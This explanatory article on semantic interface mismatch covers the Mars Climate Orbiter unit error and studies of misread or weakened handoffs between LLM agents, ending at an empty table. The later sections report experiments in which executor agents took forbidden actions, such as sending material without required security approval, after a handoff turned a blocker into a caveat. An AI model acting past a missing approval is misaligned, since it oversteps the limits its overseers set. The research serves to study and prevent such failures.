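# Semantic interface mismatch: from unit errors to natural-language messages between agents

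## What a semantic interface mismatch is

A semantic interface mismatch is a failure in which the sender and receiver of a message both accept it as valid but take it to mean different things. It can happen wherever one part of a system passes information to another, even if each part works as its builders intended. A well-known case is the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one program wrote values in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. The problem has taken a new form in software built on AI models, because these models often pass work to each other in ordinary sentences.

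An interface is where two parts of a system meet, and an interface specification is the written agreement on the format and meaning of what one part passes to the other. If a specification defines the format exactly but not the meaning, two teams can both follow it and still interpret the same data differently.

Software agents in the 1990s exchanged messages in formal languages that depended on hand-built vocabularies and proved rigid in use, according to *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the rules by which agents communicate. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads messages, decides what to do and acts through tools such as a web search or an airline's booking system. Because LLM agents can work from free text, which is ordinary prose with no required fields, a developer can connect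 two of them without first defining a vocabulary.

Developers often divide a job among several agents. An orchestrator is the agent that splits the job, assigns the pieces and collects the results. Amazon's Bedrock platform supports the same arrangement under the name "supervisor agents" (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*). A handoff is the message one agent uses to pass a task or its results to the next.

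Suppose a planning agent is arranging a business trip and tells a booking agent, "get me to New York next Tuesday". The booking agent buys a seat to John F. Kennedy airport for the coming Tuesday and reports success. The traveller meant the Tuesday after that, and wanted Newark, which is closer to the meeting. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearly identical request.

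### Three ways for a message to fail

The message reached the second agent without trouble, but the handoff still failed. A handoff can fail at three levels, and separating them helps locate the fault. Yuan and colleagues divide agent communication into the same three levels, which they call the communication, syntactic and semantic layers.

At the lowest level, the message does not arrive because the network drops it or the booking agent's server is down. Engineers have long handled such failures with checksums that detect damaged data, sequence numbers that detect gaps, and timeouts after which the sender tries again. A retry might cause the booking agent to receive the request twice and buy two seats, so the sender attaches an identifier that lets the receiver discard the duplicate.

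One level up, the message arrives but the receiver's software cannot parse it, meaning it cannot break the message into parts it can process. The usual safeguard is a schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields a message must have and the values they may take. If the booking agent's schema requires a field named "task" and the planning agent leaves it out, the software rejects the message and returns an error code, often with a hint about which field caused the error. The planning agent can then correct the message and resend it.

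At the third level, the message arrives and parses, but the receiver gives it the wrong meaning. Fleming and colleagues write their flight request in JSON, a common text format for structured data. One field names the task, "book_flight", and another holds the sentence about New York. Every field is present and every value has the right type, so the message is well-formed, meaning that it follows the agreed format whether or not its content is right. But the sentence doesn't specify which of the three airports serving the city (Kennedy, LaGuardia and Newark) to use. If the planning agent writes on a Thursday, "next Tuesday" could be five days away or twelve. The cabin class is also unspecified, and the planning agent's wording, "get me to New York", doesn't rule out a train.

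Only this third failure is a semantic interface mismatch. A lost message produces a timeout and a malformed one produces an error code, so somebody can act before any money moves. A misread message produces a booking confirmation, so people may not notice the mistake until after the money has moved.

The openness of the sentence is not yet a mismatch. If the traveller would be equally happy with any of the three airports, the booking agent's choice does no harm. The mismatch lies in the relation between what the sender intended and what this particular receiver took the message to mean, and Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, put that relation into symbols. The sender has an intended task *z\**, which it expresses in a message *m*. The receiver reconstructs from *m* a task *Z_R*, and then carries out an action *A_R*:

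*z\** → *m* → *Z_R* → *A_R*

Different wordings can describe the same task, so Yang and colleagues let 𝒵\* stand for all the descriptions equivalent to *z\**. An interpretation failure occurs when *Z_R* lies outside 𝒵\*. An execution failure occurs when the action scores below a set threshold, whatever the receiver understood. A booking agent that correctly understands "Newark, the Tuesday after next" but fails because the airline's site is down has an execution failure. An agent that takes the same request to mean Kennedy and the coming Tuesday, and books that flight without error, has an interpretation failure. Better wording might have prevented the interpretation failure, but it would not have prevented the site outage.

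Fleming and colleagues distinguish two defects in a message that can lead its receiver to the wrong task. A term may have several meanings, as "switch" does, or a request may be clear but leave out something the task needs. The phrase "next Tuesday" has the first defect, and the missing cabin class is an example of the second. In either case, they write, the receiving agent may guess, ask or refuse. Of these, guessing can cause a mismatch, and there is reason to expect LLM agents to guess often. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that LLM agents, unlike people, may make up the details that an ambiguous message lacks. It also lists a worse error, in which an agent reads a prohibition as an instruction. An agent that made this error with "not Newark" would book Newark.

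*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) sorts similar cases by how the agent uses a tool. In its clearest example, a user asks an agent to request $30 from someone, but the agent chooses the wrong tool and proposes sending money instead. In other cases the tool is right but the values passed to it are wrong or have no basis in the request. In what the paper calls interpretation-level misalignment, the action fits one possible reading of the request, but nothing justified choosing that reading. The seat to Kennedy belongs here, although one could equally call the airport code a value without a basis.

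### The standards that carry the messages

Two open standards now govern much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released, connects AI applications to outside tools and data sources (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets independent agents find each other, delegate tasks and exchange results (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

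In the New York example, the planning agent could reach the booking agent through A2A, and the booking agent could query the airline's reservation system through MCP. In August 2026, A2A moved to the foundation that already housed MCP, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

In A2A, an agent that offers its services publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. The delegating agent sees that card, a task identifier and the task's states, such as "working" or "completed". It does not see the other agent's model, memory or plan, as Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. So the planning agent cannot look inside the booking agent to check which Tuesday it is using, and can learn this only from what the booking agent reports. The booking agent can pause a task in the INPUT_REQUIRED state,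 but only if its model recognises that something is missing.

Messages in a standard format can still contain free text. An A2A message consists of parts, each of which may hold structured data or plain text. The sample request in Ghumare's guide is a text part that asks for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco's airport and adds "avoid tolls". Those two words are a constraint on what the receiving agent may do, but they are written as prose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends structured messages between agents and gives a minimal schema that requires a sender, a receiver and one of eight message types, such as "request", "inform" and "reject". The content field accepts any string. Software that enforces this schema would block a message whose type is not on the list but accept "get me to New York next Tuesday" as content. Yuan and colleagues found that most of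 the 18 protocols they surveyed also provide far more support for format than for settling meaning.

### Why testing each part misses it

Ordinary testing often misses such a fault because each team tests its part against its own reading of the interface.

Suppose one company builds a planning agent and another builds a booking agent. The planning team tests that its agent turns a traveller's request into a message with a destination and a day. The booking team tests its agent on sample messages it wrote itself, including one that mentions "next Tuesday", which it expects the agent to read as the first Tuesday to come. Both sets of tests pass. But the planning team takes "next Tuesday" to mean the Tuesday of the following week, and the specification does not define the phrase. Neither team will find the disagreement by adding more tests of the same sort, because the people who misjudged the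 other side's meaning also wrote the expected answers.

With LLM agents, the receiver's reading can also change while the message and the specification stay the same. Yang and colleagues sent the same 6,629 messages to five openly available models from different developers. They asked each model to pick the task that a message described from a short list containing the intended task, a nearby alternative and "none of these". The share of misread messages ranged from 1.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano. Part of that spread came from the order of the options, because most of Nemotron's extra misreadings occurred when the intended task was last on the list. When the intended task was first or second, the worst model still misread 3.8 times as many messages as the best. The model with the fewest misreadings also differed from one set of questions to another. A developer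 who swaps the model behind the booking agent may therefore change how the agent interprets "next Tuesday" without changing the interface.

Running the two parts together helps only if the test checks whether the receiver understood the message. Yang and colleagues also had each model answer the question in the message and scored the answer. In 32% of the cases where a model had misread the task, its answer still passed. Similarly, a test that checks only whether the booking agent bought a valid ticket to New York would pass the seat to Kennedy. The 32% needs some caution because Yang and colleagues measured reading and answering in separate runs, so a model that chose the wrong task from the list may have understood the question when answering it. The messages were also short factual questions, much simpler than a handoff between working agents. Still, the figure is a reason not to treat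 a passed test as proof that the receiver understood.

Pitre and colleagues offer indirect support from debates in which several LLM agents settle on an answer to a question. They built a catalogue of errors from 3,211 failed debates and compared how often each error occurred in those debates and in 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups. Persistent wrong framing, where the agents keep a mistaken view of the question from round to round, appeared in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. These debates are not handoffs, because all the agents work on the same question, and many of the failures concern how groups reach agreement. Still, testing each agent's reasoning separately would have done little to predict which debates failed.

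### Four proposed answers

Researchers and engineers have proposed four ways to close the gap between what a sender means and what a receiver does. The first replaces the sentence with a typed message, whose parts have declared types that software checks on sending or receipt, so the planning agent must supply an airport code and a calendar date. The second gives both agents a shared ontology, an explicit definition of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them, which would state which airports count as New York and how to resolve "next Tuesday" to a date. The third, clarification, keeps plain language but has the booking agent ask which airport and which Tuesday before it buys anything. The fourth, an end-to-end check, leaves the message alone and compares the finished booking with the traveller's original request or with an independent record such as the traveller's calendar.

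## How a unit error destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter on 11 December 1998 to study the weather on Mars and relay radio signals for the Mars Polar Lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which had built the spacecraft, monitored and commanded it during the flight, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculated its position and course. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter passed behind Mars while braking into orbit, and nobody heard from it again.

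NASA appointed an investigation board in October. The *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), published on 10 November, traced the loss to the unit error in the output of one ground program.

### From a thruster firing to a predicted path

The orbiter used reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels, to control which way it pointed. Its single solar array made it lopsided, so sunlight pushed on it unevenly and tended to turn it. The wheels absorbed that turning by spinning faster, but they had a maximum speed. The spacecraft therefore periodically fired small thrusters to hold itself steady while the wheels slowed down. Engineers called this procedure angular momentum desaturation, or AMD.

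Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, and the navigation team at JPL in Pasadena had to allow for this. After a firing, the spacecraft radioed data about it to Earth, where a program called SM_FORCES ("small forces") processed the data and wrote the results to the AMD file. The navigators used that file to model the push from each thruster and update their estimate of the trajectory.

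The AMD file was the interface between the two organisations, and the Software Interface Specification defined its format and units. The specification called for impulse in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote it in pound-force seconds. The people modelling the trajectory assumed that the numbers were metric because the specification required it.

### What the wrong unit did to each number

Impulse is a force multiplied by the time for which it acts, and it equals the mass of the object multiplied by the change in its velocity. Pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both measure impulse, so they have the same dimension and differ only in scale. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, which gives

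1 lbf·s = 4.45 N·s

Suppose a firing delivers an impulse of exactly 1 pound-force second. SM_FORCES writes "1" in the file. The navigation software takes this to mean 1 newton-second, when the true figure is 4.45. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kg at launch, so the two readings imply different changes in velocity:

true change: 4.45 ÷ 629 ≈ 7.1 mm/s

calculated change: 1 ÷ 629 ≈ 1.6 mm/s

The calculation misses 5.5 mm/s. The size of this firing is invented, but the navigation software counted the same proportion of every push, about 22%, because a wrong unit multiplies every value by the same factor.

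A velocity error of 5.5 mm/s is small, but the resulting position error keeps growing because a spacecraft does not slow down between pushes. Ignoring gravity, the orbiter would be about 470 metres from its predicted position after a day and 47 km away after a hundred days. The real errors did not grow this steadily because the navigators kept correcting their estimate with radio tracking, although the tracking revealed little of this particular error.

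The problem was worse because desaturation firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected. They had assumed that the orbiter would behave much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar arrays, on which sunlight built up far less momentum. The original plan for the orbiter included a daily 180-degree flip, nicknamed "barbecue" mode, that would have cancelled the build-up. The project dropped the flip after later studies concluded that the spacecraft did not need it, and nobody told the navigators how this would affect the trajectory.

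Random errors tend to cancel over many measurements, but the unit error always made the calculated push too small, so its effect accumulated. For firings of equal size, 10 to 14 times as many would leave 10 to 14 times as much push out of the calculation. The board concluded that the combination of frequent firings and the wrong unit caused small errors to enter the trajectory estimate throughout the nine-month journey.

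### The last two weeks

On 8 September 1999 the navigators computed the last planned course correction, and the spacecraft carried it out a week later. They were aiming for a first closest approach of 226 km above the surface. Their estimates then fell:

| When | Basis of the figure | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Target of the last planned correction | 226 km |
| 15–23 September | Estimates after the correction | 150–170 km |
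| About an hour before the braking burn | Tracking data that captured the pull of Mars | as low as 110 km |
| After the loss | Reconstruction with the corrected unit | 57 km |

The lowest altitude the orbiter could survive was 80 km. Estimates of how close it would come to Mars improved near the end because the planet was bending its path more strongly, which made the distance easier to infer.

The main engine started at 09:00:46 UTC on 23 September. The signal disappeared at 09:04:52, which was 49 seconds before the navigators expected Mars to block it. They should have heard from the orbiter again about 21 minutes later. Controllers kept trying to regain contact until 25 September. The board concluded that the orbiter had either broken up in the atmosphere or passed through it and gone back into orbit around the Sun.

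On 27 September the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies in the velocity changes. Two days later they found that the figures in the file were too low by a factor of 4.45.

### The specification that the program broke

The next day, JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999) reported the preliminary finding that one team had used English units while the other used metric. The press shortened this further, as in the Los Angeles Times headline *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. The story most people remember comes from these accounts, in which two teams used different units because no one had thought to agree on which to use.

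Both sides had accepted a written specification that required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES produced its output in pound-force seconds. Each program was correct in the units its makers had in mind, but only the navigation software used the agreed units. The specification was already clear on this point, so clearer wording would not have prevented the error.

Other retellings get the physics wrong. The thrusters and main engine worked normally, and the error was in the record of what the thrusters had done. *Two NASA failures*, a University of Washington course page, instead attributes the loss to an engine that fired too strongly because of the unit confusion. *Lost In Translation* (2009), a NASA case study for its own staff, has the factor backwards in one passage, which says the ground software increased the figures by a factor of 4.45. The file understated the push, because a given impulse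 is a smaller number in pound-force seconds than in newton-seconds.

The error was only in the ground copy of the thruster calculation. The spacecraft's onboard software performed the same calculation in metric units, and the board found no error there.

Noel Hinners, a vice president at Lockheed Martin, admitted in the Los Angeles Times article *String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault* that the company's engineers had forgotten to check the specification. "To be very blunt, it was overlooked," he said. Euler, Jolly and Curtis gave a more specific explanation in a 2001 conference paper, excerpted on Wikipedia's *Talk:Mars Climate Orbiter*. The thruster's manufacturer supplied its equations in English units. The programmers started from the software for Mars Global Surveyor, whose thruster equation included the conversion factor of 4.45, but they had to change the equation because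 the new orbiter's thruster was a different size. The factor was easy to miss inside the old equation.

The two explanations are compatible. An engineer who replaced the old equation without consulting the specification would have removed a conversion without knowing it was there. The new equation would still have produced sensible thruster figures, but in the manufacturer's units. A unit type, which attaches the unit to the number in software, would have exposed the missing conversion.

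### Why the format errors were fixed and the unit error was not

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the AMD files because the files had several format errors and incorrectly specified the quaternion, a set of four numbers that describes which way a spacecraft is pointing. While engineers worked on the files, Lockheed Martin e-mailed the navigators whenever a desaturation was happening, and the navigators estimated its effect from the timing.

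By April 1999 the engineers had fixed the file format and the navigators began to use the files, but the unit error remained. An impulse in pound-force seconds was a number of believable size in the right field, so the message was well-formed and the navigation software accepted every value.

In April, within a week of starting to use the files, the navigators could see that the data understated how far the desaturations were pushing the orbiter. They had more than five months to find the cause, but the symptom was much less informative than a format error. An unexpected drift could come from the thruster figures, the pressure of sunlight, the spacecraft's orientation or the tracking itself. The team knew it was modelling the firings badly but did not know what the mistake was.

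The format errors left the navigators without usable files to compare with the tracking data for four months, and the board concluded that this kept them from quickly detecting and investigating the unit error. The board noted in its second report, NASA (2000), that the navigation team could not receive telemetry from the ground system for almost six months.

### What the tracking could not show

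The navigators tracked the orbiter mainly by its radio signal. The frequency received by an antenna on Earth is slightly lower when the spacecraft is moving away and slightly higher when it is approaching. This Doppler shift gives the spacecraft's speed along the line of sight, the straight line between it and the antenna. Motion across that line barely changes the frequency.

During the orbiter's desaturations, most of the thrust was across the line of sight. If a push changes the velocity by Δv at an angle θ to the line, the part that Doppler tracking can observe directly is

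Δv × cos θ

If the thrust in the earlier hypothetical firing were at 80 degrees to the line of sight, tracking would show less than 1 mm/s of the missing 5.5 mm/s. At 90 degrees it would show none.

The thrust was also mostly perpendicular to the orbiter's direction of flight. A sideways push changes how close a spacecraft passes to the planet, whereas a push along the flight path mainly changes when it arrives. Because of this geometry, most of the error could not be measured directly, and it affected the orbiter's altitude at Mars, where the mission had little margin for error.

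The navigators still had some evidence of a problem. They calculated the path using Doppler data, range data (the distance to the spacecraft) and a combination of the two, and the Doppler-only results consistently placed the orbiter closer to Mars than the others did. In hindsight, the Doppler-only results overestimated the orbiter's distance from Mars the least, but at the time the navigators had no independent way to choose among the three, and they never resolved the disagreement.

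The orbiter routinely calculated the velocity change from each desaturation and transmitted the correct, metric values to Earth, but the navigation team did not learn that these values existed until long after launch. The board thought that comparing them early on with the tracking data might have uncovered the unit problem. Comparing them with the AMD file should have revealed even more, because the file's figures were always wrong by a factor of 4.45, which an engineer might well recognise as the number of newtons in a pound-force.

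The mission also had no backup method of navigation, and NASA's second report criticised the project for relying entirely on tracking a single spacecraft from Earth. For the Polar Lander, planners intended to track two spacecraft at Mars at nearly the same time and compare them, but this method was not ready when the orbiter arrived.

### What the teams failed to tell each other

The orbiter's navigators joined shortly before launch and had not helped develop the spacecraft, tested its ground software, or attended the main design reviews. One navigator and a team lead handled the approach to Mars while the operations project was also flying Mars Global Surveyor and the Polar Lander. The navigators assumed the orbiter resembled Mars Global Surveyor, so they had little reason to ask how it differed.

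When the figures disagreed, the navigators raised the matter informally and by e-mail. JPL had a formal procedure, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report, but some members of the project did not understand its purpose. Unlike an e-mail, a formal report would have put the discrepancy on official record and required someone to resolve it. According to NASA's second report, nobody filed one about the software that produced the AMD file. The board wrote that failing to use the procedure properly had helped the problem to slip "through the cracks".

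The board found that the navigators did not communicate their concerns effectively to the spacecraft team or to management, and that the spacecraft team did not understand the concerns that reached it. A harsher account in The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, blames managers who would not respond until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course", which would have been nearly impossible given what the tracking could show. The board did not describe such a refusal in its Phase I report, but it recommended that managers of the Polar Lander encourage staff to be sceptical and raise their concerns with superiors, which suggests that it thought the orbiter's staff had lacked this encouragement.

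The last chance to raise the orbiter to a safer altitude came within hours of arrival. The project had a contingency plan for a fifth course correction, TCM-5, shortly before the braking burn, but never carried it out. According to the Los Angeles Times, the navigators asked for the manoeuvre and were turned down, but according to NASA's 2009 case study, the navigation team discussed it and decided to keep to the schedule. The board recorded only that someone requested the manoeuvre and that staff discussed it verbally.

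The practical obstacles to the manoeuvre are clearer. No one had completed the analysis, tests or procedures for it. The command sequence already running on the spacecraft left no time to send new commands, execute them and check the result. Changing the orbit might also have made the orbiter too late to serve as a relay for the Polar Lander.

These obstacles stemmed from a misunderstanding of the risk. The board found that neither the spacecraft team nor the navigators fully understood how critical the manoeuvre was. The 110 km estimate was 30 km above the survivable limit, but the estimates had started at 226 km and fallen each time the data improved. The team had not done enough statistical analysis to say how far the true altitude might be from the latest estimate. The reconstructed altitude was 53 km below the 110 km estimate.

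### The root cause and the eight contributing causes

The board used a NASA procedure that defines a root cause as the first action, or failure to act, in the chain of events that policy, practice or individual care could have controlled. By that definition, it found one root cause, the failure to use metric units in the SM_FORCES code. It also listed eight contributing causes, most of which concern why the project did not find the error or recover from it.

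| Contributing cause | What the board found |
|---|---|
| 1. Modelling of velocity changes | The ground software understated the effect of the thrusters, and the tracking geometry hid much of the error |
| 2. Knowledge of the spacecraft | The navigators did not know the attitude control system well enough to interpret the errors they saw |
| 3. The fifth course correction | Staff had not prepared the manoeuvre and did not carry it out |
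| 4. Systems engineering | Knowledge did not pass properly from the development team to the operations team |
| 5. Communication | Navigators, spacecraft engineers and managers did not share their concerns effectively |
| 6. Staffing | The navigation team was too small for the work, with three missions in flight |
| 7. Training | The SM_FORCES developers needed more training in the interface specification, and other staff in problem reports |
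| 8. Verification and validation | Developers did not use the specification properly in testing, and the board saw no sign of a complete test of the ground software from end to end |

The seventh and eighth causes are the most directly related to the unit error. A tester who checked SM_FORCES output against the specification, using a firing with a known impulse in newton-seconds, would have found before launch that the output was off by a factor of 4.45. According to NASA's second report, the project had not identified this ground software as mission-critical, a designation that would have brought it a more thorough review. The report also named the development team's inexperience as a key factor in the root cause.

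NASA's managers stressed the missed checks from the beginning. Edward Weiler, who headed its space science programme, said in JPL's first announcement that the problem "was not the error" but the failure to detect it. This view also suited Lockheed Martin, whose software had broken the specification, but the two faults were separate. The unit error was enough to put the orbiter on the wrong path, and better checks could have saved it.

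Events after the loss support the board's finding about the cause. The navigation team corrected the software for the Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on the right trajectory, according to NASA's case study. The lander then crashed because of an unrelated fault in its descent software.

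## What gets lost when agents hand over work in free text

The file that misled the orbiter's navigators held numbers in agreed fields, but in the wrong unit. LLM agents usually hand over work in prose, which one model writes from a much longer record of its own work, so more can go wrong. The receiver can understand a term differently from the sender, as happened to the booking agent with "next Tuesday". The sender can weaken a requirement, for example by turning "do not book until the manager approves" into "manager's approval still pending". It can also leave out something it took for granted, such as the traveller's departure city.

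These losses matter because the receiver often has no other information. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a design for research agents that delegate their searches, the main agent's brief is the only context a sub-agent receives. When the brief held only a bare instruction, sub-agents tended to search aimlessly or look up facts that the main agent had already confirmed. The main agent sees only the sub-agent's report, so the report must cite a source for every important conclusion.

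### The sense of a term

A single word can mislead an agent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a supervisor agent relied on another agent to operate a phone app. The app's login used "username" to mean a phone number. The agent operating the app did not explain this and the supervisor did not ask, so the login kept failing.

The app at least rejected the wrong value. An error in meaning does more damage when the next step accepts it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulated office work. Someone had approved the request in one ticket, an entry in a request-tracking system, but the approval did not extend to copies of the ticket. The summary for the next agent left out this condition, so the approval, though genuine, seemed to cover a copy as well.

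The sender can also distort a question while rewriting it for another agent. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared setups in which a model delegates a question with setups in which the same model uses the search tools itself. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy, and it could make accuracy much worse on questions about events after the model's training data ended, which the model could not answer from memory. Recurring failures included distorted queries, inefficient tool use and information lost between agents, so the drop cannot be attributed to changed wording alone.

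The test by Yang and colleagues is still the clearest measurement of this loss, although a working agent gets no list of possible tasks to choose from.

### The force of a requirement

A message can keep every term intact and still mislead the receiver about what must happen first. Sun and colleagues built their main experiment around this problem. In one of their tasks, an agent must send out a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review before anyone shares such material externally, and the approval is missing. A reviewing agent marks this as a blocker and recommends requesting approval. The handoff to the next agent still mentions the approval, but describes it as a formality that someone will complete afterwards and should not delay the send. The agent that carries out the task acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send anyway.

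A blocker is a constraint that forbids an action until someone resolves it. Sun and colleagues represent it with four fields:

*z* = (*s*, *q*, *o*, *f*)

The stop status *s* means the action is forbidden for now. The prerequisite *q* is the unmet condition, and the owner *o* is whoever has the authority to settle it. The fallback *f* is something the agent may do in the meantime. In the vendor example, sending is forbidden, the prerequisite is security approval, the owner is whoever can grant it, and the fallback is to ask for it. The misleading handoff still mentioned security approval but dropped the stop status, so the executor could mention the missing approval and ignore it.

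The experiment had three separately recorded steps. A reviewer with access to the full policy identified the blocker. A second model call wrote the handoff, which contained prose, a recommended action and some status fields. The executor then chose from a short list of actions, using the handoff, the goal and any visible notes, but without access to the policy. In all 1,296 episodes, across six model configurations, the reviewer identified the blocker correctly and the permissions stayed the same. Only the handoff varied between matched episodes, so it caused the differences in what the executor did.

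In the control episodes, the blocker's fields were passed on unchanged. In the others, the researchers had the writer summarise or reframe the situation in ways common in office work.

| What happened to the blocker on the way | Blockers weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on unchanged (control) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ownership deferral: the writer leaves the missing approval to someone downstream | 76.7% | 60.8% |
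| Multihop compression: the writer summarises over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated low-risk framing: earlier notes keep calling the matter low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation: the writer fits the blocker into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution: a similar past case stands in for current approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |

A blocker counted as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, put it off, or left out information the next agent needed to respect it.

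Compression weakened more blockers than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how the executor uses the message as well as on the damage to it. The fallback may explain part of this gap, since nearly half of the compressed handoffs still named a safe alternative. In a separate test on other damaged handoffs, restoring only the fallback cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 10.9%, though this repair also changed the recommended action.

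Damage to a message can also build up before it affects what an agent does. In a smaller test, a light summary weakened a quarter of the blockers and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff weakened all of them, and the executor took the forbidden action in 54.2% of runs. Two heavier kinds of compression raised that to around 80%. These procedures changed the length, wording and number of steps together, so the test cannot separate the effects of these changes.

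#### Repairing the message and guarding the action

Sun and colleagues then gave the executor 64 handoffs from earlier runs, nearly all of them damaged, by two routes each, for a total of 128 runs per test. Without repair, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose the forbidden action in 85.2%. After the researchers added all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

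The most important field was the stop status, which says plainly that the missing approval forbids the action. When the repair omitted the prerequisite, the owner or the fallback, the executor still recognised more than 90% of the blockers and took no forbidden actions. When it omitted the stop status, the executor recognised only 40.6% of the blockers, and 7.0% of runs ended in a forbidden action. In the separate test mentioned above, adding the stop status alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite, which names the missing approval, cut them to 73.4%.

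The researchers also kept the damaged handoffs and changed the executor's instructions instead. Telling the executor to check whether the action was authorized cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A stricter prompt, a supplied permission record, and an instruction to request human approval each brought the rate to 0.0%.

The handoff text was unchanged, and 95.3% of the handoffs still presented a weakened blocker. Another agent that used the same handoff for planning, or as a record of the reviewer's findings, would start from the weakened account unless it did its own check. A test of only the executor's actions would have missed the problem.

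#### How far the figures carry

The executor's standing instructions matter most when interpreting these results. The executor had to treat the handoff as authoritative, take the fallback when it met an explicit blocker, and treat caveats as non-blocking. Once a writer had turned a blocker into a caveat, an executor that went ahead was following its instructions. The rates of forbidden action therefore apply to an obedient executor with no other source of information, and the strong effect of the stop status is partly due to the same instructions. The instructions had less influence on the share of weakened blockers, because that score measures the handoff itself.

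The researchers chose the conditions to put pressure on the blocker, so although ownership deferral weakened it 76.7% of the time, the experiment does not show how often agents defer ownership in ordinary work. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. In the multihop condition, a single model response simulated the whole chain of steps. Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they rebuilt the workflow in AutoGen and LangGraph, two common frameworks for multi-agent software, but with only eight runs per condition in each.

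The scoring also depended partly on status fields that the writing model filled in about its own handoff. To check the scoring, five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. Their majority view of whether the handoff still constrained action matched the automatic score in 93.2% of the cases where they reached a clear verdict. They agreed with the score on whether the handoff preserved the owner in only 65% of cases, so the findings about ownership as a separate field are less reliable.

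The models differed widely in how often they took forbidden actions. Pooled over all conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini took none, although its handoffs weakened 22.7% of blockers. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with its reasoning mode on, took the forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. More reasoning did not reliably help. In additional tests, GPT-5.4 weakened 2.9% of blockers without its reasoning mode and 17.6% with it, though each figure comes from only 68 episodes.

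### The context the sender took for granted

In the vendor example, the information about the missing approval was still in the text. Agents also leave facts out entirely, often because the sender has known them for so long that the brief seems complete without them.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models build AI agents for businesses, provides a measurable case. In the researchers' own setup, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and delegates the programming to a coding sub-agent in free text. The agents being built receive attached documents in a field named "file_data". The orchestrator's instructions include this name, but the sub-agent sees only what the orchestrator writes. The guidance on delegating calls for relevant context but includes no instruction to copy field names exactly.

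In one build of an agent that checks documents for policy violations, the orchestrator, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, told the sub-agent that "The document text is whatever is in the input". The resulting code looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64", but not "file_data", so the finished agent did not see the contract it was supposed to review. It scored 0.37 out of 1, compared with 0.50 for another build whose sub-agent was told to decode the "file data".

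The researchers searched 292 builds by seven models for this fault and found it in 29. Only three of the seven tasks involved attachments, and the rate among their builds was 23%. Of the 29 cases, 24 came from the document-checking task. Its specification had no section on the interface, whereas the specification for customer calls included an explicit instruction for the builder to decode the field. The search matched literal names and did not count details that arrived after the sub-agent had written the code, so it may have missed some losses.

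Stronger models mostly avoided the fault. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, an openly available model, never lost the field in 18 builds each. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4 of 18, and OpenAI's smaller open model GPT-OSS-120B in 8 of 18. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also ran in their makers' own coding tools, where one agent reads the specification and writes the code, and none of them failed to read the attachments there. In the document-checking task, builds that lost the field scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the rest. Some of that gap probably reflects differences in model strength, since weaker models lost the field more often and also tended to build worse agents.

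Of 54 failures to follow the agreed input or output format, 29 arose in the handoff. In another 19, the orchestrator had not obtained the required fields from the customer. In the remaining 6, the sub-agent had the right information but still made a mistake.

#### When the missing fact decides the case

A lost field name makes a program fail to read a file. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) studies facts whose loss changes whether an agent obeys the rules. The agents act as analysts at a simulated bank, checking customers' identities and looking for signs of money laundering. The bank's policy determines when an analyst must escalate a case for further review.

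Li and Wang gave the same cases to three agent setups. In the first, a single agent did all the work. In the second, an intake agent passed a summary to a research agent, which passed a summary to the agent that made the decision. In the third, an orchestrator assigned work to sub-agents and saw only their reports. They counted how often an agent found a fact that mattered under the policy but that was then lost in the handoffs. The figures below cover cases in which the fact had to cross two handoffs to reach the agent that needed it.

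| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator and sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
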